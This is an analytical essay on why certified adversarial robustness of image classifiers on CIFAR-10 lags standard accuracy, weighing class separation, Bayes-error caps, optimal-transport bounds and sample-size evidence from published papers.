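Suppose the four points above are the only possible inputs, and the training set contains only 0 (class A) and 5 (class B). These are 5 apart, so the training set is better separated than the full classes. Nearest-neighbour classification now puts the boundary at 2.5. The unseen point 4 gets the correct label, but a shift of slightly more than 1.5 can change it. The unseen point 11 is closer to 5 than to 0, so it gets the label B, which is wrong even without a perturbation.

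Let D be the distance from a test image to the nearest training image of another class, and d the distance to the nearest training image of its own class. The argument from the proof then certifies the image for perturbations smaller than (D − d)/2. Separation guarantees that D is large but doesn't limit d, so the certified radius can still be small. The theorem can set d to zero because every real image belongs to the support of its own class.

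Zhang, Jiang and colleagues built this classifier as a neural network in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021). Each unit in an l-infinity distance net computes the l-infinity distance between its input and a list of stored weights. The first layer of their network has one unit per training image, with the image as its weights, and the second layer finds the smallest distance for each class. If the training set is r-separated, the network's certified accuracy on that set is 100% at radius r (Zhang and colleagues require a separation strictly greater than 2r, which avoids the tie).

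For CIFAR-10, that network would have 50,000 units in its first layer and would in effect store the training set. Zhang and colleagues prove that it exists but don't propose using it. The l-infinity distance net they trained certifies 40.06% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255.

With enough data, d becomes small. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show how much data is enough in the worst case. Suppose each image has n pixel values and some classifier is robust at l-infinity radius δ on the whole distribution. Then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^n training images are enough for nearest-neighbour classification to reach 99% robust accuracy on average at radius δ/2, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up.

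Such a number comes from dividing the range of each pixel value into ⌈1/δ⌉ pieces, which cuts the space of all images into ⌈1/δ⌉^n cells. Two images in the same cell differ by at most δ in every value. Images of different classes are at least 2δ apart, so any training image in the same cell as a test image must have the same label as the test image. The training set only has to be large enough that a new image nearly always falls in a cell that contains a training image.

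If all possible CIFAR-10 images were as well separated as the training set, δ would be about 27/255 and the formula would give a requirement of 37 × 10^3072 images. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space, so the true requirement is lower, but a guarantee based on separation alone has no practical use with 50,000 images.

There is also some direct evidence that nearest-neighbour classification does badly on photographs. *RAB* (2020), a paper on defending against tampered training data, tested it with three neighbours and found much lower certified accuracy on raw MNIST and CIFAR-10 images than on tabular data. Tampered training data is a different problem, though, and an experiment with random labels gives a better estimate for CIFAR-10.

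### The same images with random labels

Yang and colleagues gave every training and test image a random label and measured the distances again. If separation were a sign that a dataset is easy to learn, it should disappear when the labels are meaningless. The table shows the distance from test images to the nearest training image with a different label. The last column shows the distance that separation requires, which is twice the radius they used for each dataset.

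| Dataset | Minimum, real labels | Minimum, random labels | Average, real labels | Average, random labels | Required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.290 | 0.990 | 0.904 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.098 | 0.479 | 0.475 | 0.063 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.063 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.483 | 0.010 |

CIFAR-10 with random labels is still separated at 8/255. The minimum distance between differently labeled images is 0.125 within the training set, which would allow a radius of almost 16/255, and 0.098 between test and training images, which would allow about 12/255. The existence theorem applies to these labels as it does to the real ones, and the network of Zhang and colleagues would certify every training image with its random label. But no classifier can learn to predict random labels for new images, so any classifier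 would be right about 10% of the time. Separation at the usual radius therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier can do better than chance on test images.

Where random labels destroy the separation, duplicates or near-duplicates seem to be responsible. Restricted ImageNet contains many exact duplicates, and the minimum distance between classes falls to zero as soon as two copies get different labels. In the SVHN training set the minimum falls to 0.012, or three steps on the 8-bit pixel scale, presumably because some pairs are almost identical. With random labels, MNIST remains separated at radius 0.1 but not at 0.3, so its separation at 0.3 does depend on the real labels.

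Yang and colleagues interpret the experiment more favourably, taking the drop in the minimum distance to show that images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes. This is true for the very closest pairs. On CIFAR-10, the minimum distance between differently labelled training images is 0.212 with real labels and 0.125 with random ones. But the averages suggest that this difference hardly matters for a typical CIFAR-10 image.

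With ten random labels, nine out of ten training images have a different label from any given test image. The nearest one with a different label is usually the nearest image of any kind, and 0.475 is approximately the average distance to it. With the real CIFAR-10 labels, the nearest image of another class is 0.479 away on average, which is only 0.004 further, or about one 8-bit step. If the classes formed clusters in pixel space, the nearest image would usually be from the same class and all other classes would be much further away. MNIST shows some clustering, with a difference of 0.086, but CIFAR-10 shows almost none.

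This gives a rough limit on what nearest-neighbour classification could certify. To certify a test image at 8/255, D has to exceed d by more than 16/255, or 0.063. D is never less than the distance to the nearest image of any class, and exceeds it by around 0.004 on average, so the gap can be larger than 0.063 for at most about 6% of test images. The random-label average slightly overstates the distance to the nearest image, so the limit could be somewhat higher, but probably not above 10%. The constructed network that certifies 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set would therefore certify fewer than about 10% of test images, far below the trained network's 40.06%.

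The l-infinity distance helps explain why separation is so easy to satisfy. Two CIFAR-10 images are close only if all 3,072 of their values are close, so a single value that differs by 54/255 is enough to separate them. Two unrelated photographs will nearly always have such a value, whatever they show.

Distances in l2 depend on every pixel, but on CIFAR-10 they don't seem to reflect the content of the pictures very well either. Dai and colleagues calculated the optimal loss for each pair of classes at radius 4, where overlaps are common. The loss was highest for birds and deer, and it was also high for birds and frogs and for frogs and deer. People don't confuse these animals, so I suspect the losses are high because the pictures have similar backgrounds and colours. On MNIST at radius 3, the loss was highest for 4 and 9 and for 7 and 9, which do look alike.

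### Networks trained on the test set

The existence theorem does not show whether an ordinary neural network could represent a robust classifier for real images. Yang and colleagues checked this by including the test images in the training data. They used standard architectures and robust self-training, a method that combines the loss on unperturbed images with the loss on attacked ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack (%) | Standard accuracy (%) | Radius |
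| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 99.90 | 100.00 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 99.98 | 99.99 | 0.1 |

The radius of 0.031 is about 8/255. Without the test images in training, the same architecture and method reached 41.75% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The network in the table isn't a usable classifier, but it shows that a standard architecture can fit these particular images almost perfectly within the perturbation radius, and that gradient descent can find that fit when given the labels.

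Yang and colleagues measured robustness only with attacks and reported no proofs. The adversarially trained teachers in the previous section had near-zero certified accuracy, so we can't assume a verifier would succeed on Yang and colleagues' networks. Zhang and colleagues' construction can certify every test image if its first layer contains the test images and they are separated from one another, but it does so by looking up their labels.

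### From datasets to distributions

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem and measurements together don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution, because the theorem is about the distribution's supports and they measured only finite sets of images. They argue that images close to another class must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets, and that high robust accuracy on those test sets should therefore be possible. To get a perfect classifier for the whole distribution, one has to assume that the collected images represent the supports.

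The first part of this argument seems right. If even 1% of CIFAR-10 images were within 16/255 of a training image from another class, we would expect about 100 of them among the 10,000 test images, and Yang and colleagues found none. But this result only covers distances to the 50,000 training images, and a test image could be very close to a possible photograph of another class that nobody has taken.

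Adding examples to a dataset can also reduce the minimum distance between classes, but never increase it. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 under l2 perturbations, Dai and colleagues compared the optimal loss on 1,000 training images per digit with the optimal loss on the full training set, which has about six times as many.

| l2 radius | Optimal loss, 1,000 images per digit | Optimal loss, full training set |
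| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 |
| 2.5 | 0.0193 | 0.0260 |
| 3 | 0.0877 | 0.1098 |
| 3.5 | 0.2283 | 0.2587 |

At radius 2 the loss more than doubles but stays below half a percent. At the larger radii it rises by 13% to 35% of its earlier value. These results cover one set of three digits, at radii where some images already overlap, so they can't be extrapolated to CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the closest known pair would have to be less than a third as far apart to matter. The increases do mean that the optimal loss on a finite dataset is likely to be lower than on the distribution it came from.

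## Does the data distribution itself cap robust accuracy?

The images in CIFAR-10 are well separated, but the classes in the distribution they came from might still overlap once an attacker can perturb the images. Then no classifier could be both accurate and robust, and part of the gap between certified and standard accuracy would be permanent. Arguments for such a cap rely on artificial distributions in which accuracy and robustness conflict, and on estimates of how much the classes overlap in real datasets.

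### One strong feature and many weak ones

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed the best-known example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of many weak features is normally distributed with mean η × y and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose p = 95%, η = 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03 × y and standard deviation 0.01. An attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 against the label shifts that mean to −0.03 × y.

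| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack, l-infinity radius 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% |
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p) at any radius of 2η or more. With p = 95% the limit is 19δ, so 99% standard accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit exists because the strong feature contradicts the label on 5% of inputs. A classifier can exceed 95% standard accuracy only by relying on the weak features for those inputs, and the attack makes the other 95% look just like those 5%.

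This limits very accurate classifiers, but it is a much weaker limit on robust accuracy. A classifier that gives up five points of standard accuracy can reach 95% robust accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, solve a similar problem exactly for two normal distributions with opposite means. The best l-infinity attack moves each feature towards zero by its mean or by the radius, whichever is smaller, so features whose means are no larger than the radius no longer help to distinguish the classes. For one strong feature that is 95% accurate alone and 10,000 weak ones with mean 0.03, their formula gives a best standard accuracy of 99.97% and a best robust accuracy of 94.7% at radius 0.03.

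Yang and colleagues reply that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated. Normal variables can take any value, so the supports of the two classes overlap completely. Even without the noise, the weak features of the two classes would be only 2η apart, which makes r equal to η. The theorem applies only to attacks with a radius of at least 2r, but separation can only protect up to r. For the CIFAR-10 training images, 2r is 54/255, far above the usual attack radius of 8/255. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to data like these, though networks may still rely on weak features that an attacker can reverse.

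### A cap estimated from Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to calculate the cap on robust accuracy for real datasets. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could have when the input doesn't fully determine the label. For example, if a blurry picture has a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time.

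To include robustness, Zhang and Sun use a convolution to spread each class's probability density evenly over the perturbation ball around every point. This lowers the peaks and moves the edges outwards, so classes that lay side by side overlap. Zhang and Sun prove that this never lowers the Bayes error.

The Bayes error after spreading the density is a lower bound on robust error. Spreading is equivalent to moving each input to a random point in the ball around it, and an attacker who picks the worst point in that ball causes at least as much error.

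They test the idea on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and two artificial datasets with two features each, Moons (two interlocking crescents) and Chan. At radius 0.15, the spreading raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan. To calculate the cap, they use a stricter formula that also counts every input within the radius of the boundary between the spread-out classes as an error. The last column of the table gives their results with SABR.

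| Dataset | l-infinity radius | Cap (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moons | 0.15 | 85.72 | 84.24 |
| Chan | 0.15 | below 40 | 32.35 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | about 75 | 73.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49 | 60.12 |

The figure for Chan follows from their statement that the caps exceed certified accuracy by 1.5 to 7.1 points.

The 67.49% cap comes from the data alone, so it should hold for uncertified networks as well as certified ones. No certified network in these comparisons has exceeded it. The best published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 62.84% at the time, and AD-CERT has since reached 65.08%. But AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher classifies 72.41% of images correctly under attack at 2/255, and the network with 74% in Brau and colleagues' survey reaches that figure at 8/255, a radius four times as large. Attacks give only an upper bound on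 robust accuracy, but for the cap to hold, they would have to be missing adversarial examples on more than 6% of test images for the network in the survey.

### Where the 67.49% comes from

Zhang and Sun prove in an appendix that the Bayes error is zero if no input occurs with two different labels. The CIFAR-10 training set has no such input, since its closest images with different labels are 54/255 apart. Spreading each image by 2/255 doesn't make images with different labels overlap, so any overlap must come from the step that turns the images into a continuous density.

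For that step they use kernel density estimation, which replaces every training image with a small cloud of probability and adds the clouds together. The width of the cloud, called the bandwidth, is a choice. With two images 10 units apart, one from each class, a perturbation radius of 2 and normally distributed clouds, the highest possible robust accuracy depends on the bandwidth like this:

| Standard deviation of each cloud | Highest possible robust accuracy |
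| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 93.3% |
| 5 | 72.6% |

Every row uses the same images. Good methods exist for choosing the bandwidth when a dataset has few features and many examples, but CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values per image and only 5,000 training images per class, far too few to estimate a density in that many dimensions without strong assumptions.

Zhang and Sun don't state the shape or bandwidth of the clouds they used for CIFAR-10, or explain how they computed the convolution for images. The method they name works on a grid, and a grid with only two cells per pixel value would have 2^3072 cells, so they must have made some approximation. Without these details, nobody can check whether the 67.49% figure would hold with a different bandwidth.

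The formula also has a problem that would remain even if the density were known. As written, it calculates the robust error of one classifier, the best one for the spread-out density, on inputs that the spreading has already perturbed once. Suppose class A is always at 0, class B is always at 1 and the radius is 0.4. A threshold at 0.5 is then perfectly accurate and robust. Spreading turns A into the interval from −0.4 to 0.4 and B into the interval from 0.6 to 1.4. The formula then counts everything between 0.2 and 0.8, a quarter of the spread-out probability, as too close to the boundary, so it gives a cap of 75% when the true maximum is 100%.

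The result for Chan has the same problem. Its two classes are equally common, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is correct on half the inputs, and no perturbation can change its answer. Its certified accuracy is therefore 50%, which exceeds the result's cap of less than 40%.

The basic argument still holds despite these objections, because overlap limits robust accuracy wherever it exists. The Bayes error without any spreading is also a valid limit. Zhang and Sun estimate this error at between 3.1% and 5.2% for the two image datasets, which would cap robust accuracy at around 95%.

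The cap on robust accuracy should be higher if a classifier may fail on a small share of the perturbations around an input. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) studies this relaxed requirement. The Bayes error still limits accuracy, but the limit corresponds to worst-case robustness in a much smaller ball.

### Zero overlap from the same images

Optimal transport gives lower bounds on robust error without estimating a density. For two classes with equally many images, the calculation goes like this:

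1. Mark every pair of differently labelled images that are at most twice the radius apart. Any classifier must fail on at least one image in each marked pair.
2. Find the largest possible set of marked pairs in which no image appears twice.
3. Divide the number of pairs in that set by the total number of images. With 2,000 images per class and 100 pairs, the lowest possible error is 100/4,000, or 2.5%.

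Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier achieves this lower bound on error exactly, so the bound can't be improved for the given images. For CIFAR-10 cats and horses, the bound stays at zero up to an l-infinity radius of about 0.2, or 51/255. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) derives the same kind of bound with a different proof. For cats and dogs, its bound is still zero at 40/255, five times the usual radius of 8/255.

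With more than two classes, knowing which pairs of images have overlapping balls around them is not always enough to find the lowest possible robust error. Suppose three equally likely images come from three classes. If each pair of balls overlaps but no point lies in all three, the best classifier has a robust error of one half. If all three balls share a point, the error rises to two thirds. The multi-class method of Dai and colleagues accounts for this difference. They find that adversarially trained networks fall much further short of the best possible classifier on multi-class problems than on two-class ones.

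The transport bound can be positive even when no labels are ambiguous, because classes that never overlap can still be closer together than twice the radius. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) uses this to derive bounds from the geometry of the classes, whereas earlier theoretical results had mostly started from a classifier's errors on unperturbed inputs.

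The same CIFAR-10 images give a best possible robust error of zero by one method and 32.5% by another. Pydi and Jog show how this can happen by doing both kinds of calculation for l2 perturbations. When they treat the images as the whole distribution, the lowest possible error at radius 3 is zero. When they center a normal distribution on each image, it is at least 25%. They give two reasons for using normal distributions: adding noise to training images is common practice, and the true distribution is likely not perfectly separable at large radii.

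Their clouds are very wide, though, with a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes. The nearest image of another class is more than 8 away on average, so the standard deviation must be above 4 for each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise like that would make any photograph unrecognisable. Two images at the average distance are two standard deviations apart, so even the best classifier would confuse their noisy copies 16% of the time before any attack. Most of the 25% therefore probably comes from the noise.

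Neither calculation describes the true distribution. Treating the dataset's images as the whole distribution is too optimistic, because new photographs can only bring the classes closer together. Adding clouds around the images assumes that the classes overlap, and the clouds' width determines how much. Still, the transport bounds show that a cap on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy well below 100% would have to come from images unlike those in the dataset.

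### Wrong labels and ambiguous pictures

Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that the datasets are well separated. They answer that photography and compression lose information, so some uncertainty about the label is inevitable. As evidence they cite CIFAR-10H, a relabelling of the CIFAR-10 test set by Joshua Peterson and colleagues. People disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the images.

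The share of images that are truly ambiguous is probably much smaller than the share with any disagreement, because around 50 people labelled each image and a single dissenting answer counts as disagreement. If every annotator clicked the wrong label 0.8% of the time at random, about a third of the images would have at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.992^50 is 33%).

Standard accuracy is a better guide to how much the official labels can be trusted. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported a vision transformer, pre-trained on a much larger image collection, that classified 99.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. That score would be very unlikely if wrong and ambiguous labels made more than about 1% of the test set unpredictable. It is also hard to reconcile with a Bayes error of 3% or more, unless the Bayes error refers to individual annotators' answers instead of the official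 labels.

Wrong test labels also explain little of the gap between standard and certified accuracy. If an image of a cat has the label "dog", a good classifier is marked wrong with or without an attack, so both scores fall by the same amount. Ambiguous images can widen the gap, because a classifier may get them right by a small margin that a perturbation can remove.

### When the perturbation changes the true class

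Robustness is only desirable if the true class is the same throughout the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits until people read them as different digits, while staying within radii that researchers had used for certification. Classifiers trained to be robust often kept their original prediction, which was wrong for the new image.

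One of their l-infinity radii was 0.4. Half the smallest distance between MNIST training images of different classes is 0.369, so some balls of radius 0.4 around images of different classes overlap, and no classifier can be perfectly robust at that radius, even on the training set.

These examples are a good argument against using such large radii, but they don't necessarily lower the measured score. Certified accuracy treats the original label as correct everywhere in the ball, even where a person would see another digit, so a classifier that keeps that label throughout gets full credit. The score has to fall only if the altered image is also close to an image of the other class in the test distribution.

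Zhang and Sun calculate a second version of certified accuracy in which every neighbour of an image must also receive its own correct label. This requirement lowers certified accuracy from 73.78% to 41.66% on FashionMNIST and from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 drop is puzzling because no known CIFAR-10 image has a differently labelled training image within 2/255, and a certified network gives all the neighbours in the ball the same label. The drop seems to require neighbours that aren't in the dataset, so it too depends on assumptions about the density.

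On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 rarely changes which object a person sees, although it could do so when the image was already ambiguous. Perturbations that change the true class therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap between certified and standard accuracy at these radii.

### Do certified networks fail on the same images?

If some images were impossible to classify robustly, every certified network should fail on them. In CTBench, Mao and colleagues found that networks from different certified training methods share many mistakes, more than they would if their failures were independent.

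Suppose four networks each certify 35% of the test images. If their failures were independent, all four would fail to certify 0.65^4, or 18%, of the images. If they failed on the same images, that share would be 65%.

A cap would produce shared mistakes, but they could have other causes. The networks in CTBench learn from the same training images, mostly with the same CNN7 architecture and with losses based on interval bounds. They would all fail on an image that is unusual for its class, or that needs a feature these losses penalize. Checking whether the strongest adversarially trained networks also fail on these images would be more informative, because if they succeed on an image, the image itself can't be what makes the other networks fail.

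### How much of the gap could a cap explain?

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best evidence about the cap is the network that classifies 74% of test images correctly under attack. If the attacks found nearly all the adversarial examples that exist, the cap is between 74% and 100%. The best certified accuracy is 40.39%, so the data distribution would leave at least 33 points of the shortfall unexplained. The unexplained gap is probably larger, because 74% is only the best result so far.

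The attacks may have missed some adversarial examples, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. On AD-CERT's student network at 8/255, proofs show that attacks missed adversarial examples on at most 0.85% of the test images. Attacks might miss more on an adversarially trained network, but they would have to miss them on a third of the test set for the true robust accuracy to be at the certified level instead of 74%.

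At 2/255 the argument is less decisive. A network's robust accuracy is at least as high at 2/255 as at 8/255, so the cap is also at least 74%. Certified accuracy is 65.08%, and a cap can't explain the roughly nine points between them. The optimal-transport bounds and the 99.5% standard accuracy both suggest that the cap is well above 74%, and that ambiguous images and wrong labels lower it by a few points at most.

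## Does robust classification of separated data need more training examples?

If overlap between the classes explains only a few points of the gap, a classifier that is both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10 probably exists, and the difficulty is learning it from 50,000 training images. Ordinary training can produce an accurate classifier from those images, but a robust one could need many more. In theory, robustness can require anywhere from no extra examples to exponentially many, depending on the data, so experiments have to show where photographs fall in that range.

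### Two noisy classes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two artificial classes with d features. Classes +1 and −1 have means θ and −θ, where θ is a fixed vector of length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about +1 or −1. Each feature also has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c.

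In this model a single training example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as a list of weights, and classifies new inputs by the sign of their weighted sum. Some rough arithmetic shows why this works, and why it fails under an l-infinity attack of radius ε:

1. The means contribute about d to the weighted sum, one unit per feature.
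2. The noise in the weights multiplies the noise in the new input. These products have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves about σ² × √d, or c² × d. If c is small, the means win.
3. The attacker moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight. Now nothing cancels, and the noise has made the weights large, so the sum moves by roughly ε × c × d^(5/4). For a fixed ε, this exceeds d when d is large enough.

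Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, and the attack stops working once n reaches the order of ε² × √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy at any radius up to 1/4. Their lower bound is nearly as large. With fewer than about ε² × √d / log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, about the same as a classifier that always gives the same answer.

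With Gaussian noise, the two classes aren't strictly separated, but they barely overlap, and a classifier that knew θ would almost never fail, even under attack. The extra examples are needed only to learn θ more precisely.

Robust classification also doesn't need that many extra examples in this model. For an image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55, and at radius 1/4 the product ε² × √d is only about 3.5. The theorems don't specify their constants, so these numbers don't predict how much more data CIFAR-10 would need, but nothing in the model suggests that robustness takes millions of times more data.

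In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, some classifiers can be robust without extra training examples. Every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 doesn't, because the rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST is similar to this model because most of its pixels are almost black or almost white, and adding a rounding layer gave nearly the best robustness known at the time for radius 0.1. Rounding is much less useful on CIFAR-10, whose colours take many intermediate values.

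### Separated classes and straight boundaries

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, assume that some linear classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. They compare the expected share of errors after n training examples:

- For every learning algorithm, some distribution of this kind leaves a robust error of at least a constant times d/n.
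- The maximum-margin algorithm, which puts the boundary as far as possible from both classes, has a standard error of at most a constant times ρ²/n. Here ρ is the aspect ratio, the l2 diameter of the data divided by the l2 distance from the boundary to the nearest point.

If the aspect ratio stays constant while d grows, robust learning needs about d times as many examples as standard learning. This is because the classes may be exactly r from the boundary on each side. A robust boundary then has to be in almost exactly the right place, and only examples close to it can be used to locate it. Standard learning needs fewer examples because a boundary can be some distance off and still classify everything correctly.

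The dependence on d goes away if the data are linearly separable at a larger radius, r + γ. For such data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an algorithm whose robust error at radius r is of order Δ²/(γ² × n), where Δ is the diameter of the input space.

The favourable result doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, even though its classes are far apart, because linear classifiers do badly on it. Classes can be well separated without having a straight boundary between them, as in the earlier example with four points on a line.

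### A robust rule too complicated to learn

Prach and Lampert construct a family of problems in which separation is no help at all. Each problem works like this:

1. An input has d − 1 large features, each +1 or −1 at random, and one small feature.
2. A rule φ assigns +1 or −1 to every combination of the large features. The rule is a random choice from all possible rules, so its value for one combination carries no information about its value for any other.
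3. The small feature equals δ × φ for some tiny δ, and the label is the sign of the small feature.

A perfectly robust classifier exists. It rounds each large feature to +1 or −1 and looks up φ, so no perturbation smaller than 1 can change its output. An accurate classifier is trivial to learn, because the sign of the small feature is always the right label.

Learning a robust classifier is close to impossible. An attacker with a radius of δ can set the small feature to zero, which leaves only the large features. The training set contains the value of φ only for the combinations of large features that appear in it. For every other combination, the learner has to guess and is right half the time.

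With 50,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert's formula gives 22 large features, which have 4,194,304 combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so the average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. The number of examples needed doubles with each additional large feature, so it grows exponentially with the dimension.

Inputs with different labels always differ by 2 in at least one large feature, so the classes are separated at r = 1 while δ can be arbitrarily small. The extra separation that helped linear classifiers doesn't help here, because the robust rule has no pattern. The construction proves that separation and high standard accuracy together don't guarantee that robust learning is feasible. Photographs surely do have patterns, since people can recognise animals they have never seen before. Whether CIFAR-10 resembles the construction even mildly is an empirical question.

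### Fitting the training set, failing on the test set

The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified the training set almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on the test set, which was the best published result at the time. They suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

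Yang and colleagues used a ten-step attack to measure the gap between training and test accuracy on four datasets. Without perturbation, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labels 99.84% of training images and 83.51% of test images. The table lists test accuracy under attack and the gap, which add up to training accuracy under attack.

| Dataset | l-infinity radius | Training, under attack (%) | Test, under attack (%) | Gap |
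| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.95 | 98.03 | 1.92 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 79.91 | 54.17 | 25.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.45 | 43.51 | 49.94 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 90.48 | 82.25 | 8.23 |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network resists attacks on nearly all of its training images but fewer than half of its test images. An ordinary network's accuracy on unperturbed images drops only 6 points from training to test. So adversarial training fits the training images robustly, and most of its loss in robust accuracy occurs on new images.

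Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. They tried it with several training methods, including TRADES, which penalises changes in the scores under attack. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Dropout | Training, under attack (%) | Test, under attack (%) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
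| Adversarial training | no | 93.45 | 43.51 | 49.94 |
| Adversarial training | yes | 87.12 | 43.07 | 44.05 |
| Robust self-training | no | 85.29 | 41.75 | 43.54 |
| Robust self-training | yes | 73.31 | 40.24 | 33.07 |
| TRADES | no | 91.23 | 48.58 | 42.65 |
| TRADES | yes | 78.81 | 52.32 | 26.49 |

Yang and colleagues count the narrower gaps as better generalisation, which overstates the improvement. For adversarial training and robust self-training, test accuracy under attack fell slightly, and the gap narrowed only because the networks fitted the training set less well. Dropout did improve test accuracy for TRADES, but this accounted for only 3.7 of the 16.2 points by which the gap narrowed. On SVHN, the adversarially trained network's gap fell from 25.74 to 6.48 points, but its test accuracy under attack rose by less than four points.

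A large gap is thus good evidence that a method overfits, but closing it has little value in itself. It is more useful to measure how much test accuracy improves as the training set grows.

### What more photographs are worth

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of training set size by training Lipschitz-bounded networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. When they kept one image in k, they made k times as many passes through the data, so that every network was trained with the same amount of computation. At an l2 radius of 36/255, certified accuracy rose by about five percentage points each time the training set doubled. More passes over a fixed set of images helped much less, and the benefit soon levelled off.

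With all 50,000 images, certified accuracy was about 62%, compared with a standard accuracy of 94% for an ordinary network on the same data. If every doubling of the training set kept adding five points, closing the gap would take between six and seven doublings, or about four million images. The gain per doubling must eventually shrink, as it does on MNIST, where accuracy is already high.

Fully connected networks, which make no assumptions about the layout of an image, reached about the same certified accuracy as convolutional networks when trained for long enough. Convolution usually improves standard accuracy greatly, because it builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, which the network would otherwise have to learn from data. That assumption seems to help certified accuracy little, at least in these networks.

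Prach and Lampert offer a tentative explanation for the steady gain per doubling. If a prediction depends mostly on the few training images closest to the test image, the chance that one more image is among them falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training images. Summed over the added images, these chances grow as log n, which rises by the same amount with each doubling. The distances they measured in CIFAR-10 shrink with n as if the images had about 28 dimensions, so doubling the dataset brings the nearest neighbour only about 2.4% closer. They estimate that it would take more than 10^31 images for typical neighbours to be at an l2 distance of about 1. Trained networks do much better than nearest-neighbour classification, so they don't necessarily need that many images, but the slow decrease in distance is consistent with the slow rise in accuracy.

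### Features too faint for a robust classifier

The small feature in Prach and Lampert's construction might have a counterpart in photographs. To look for one, they split the CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then retrained an ordinary network and a Lipschitz-bounded one on only some of the components.

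| Components kept | Share of variance (%) | Ordinary network, standard accuracy (%) | Lipschitz-bounded network, certified accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| All 3,072 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance. Using only these components, an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy on test images, while a Lipschitz-bounded network certifies only 9% of its own training images. CIFAR-10 therefore contains low-variance directions that are very useful for standard accuracy but contribute almost nothing to certified accuracy.

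The third row comes closest to the construction. It combines the faint components with the 16 strongest, which a network can fit but which are little help in classifying new images. Compared with the full images, an ordinary network loses eight points and the Lipschitz-bounded network loses 27.

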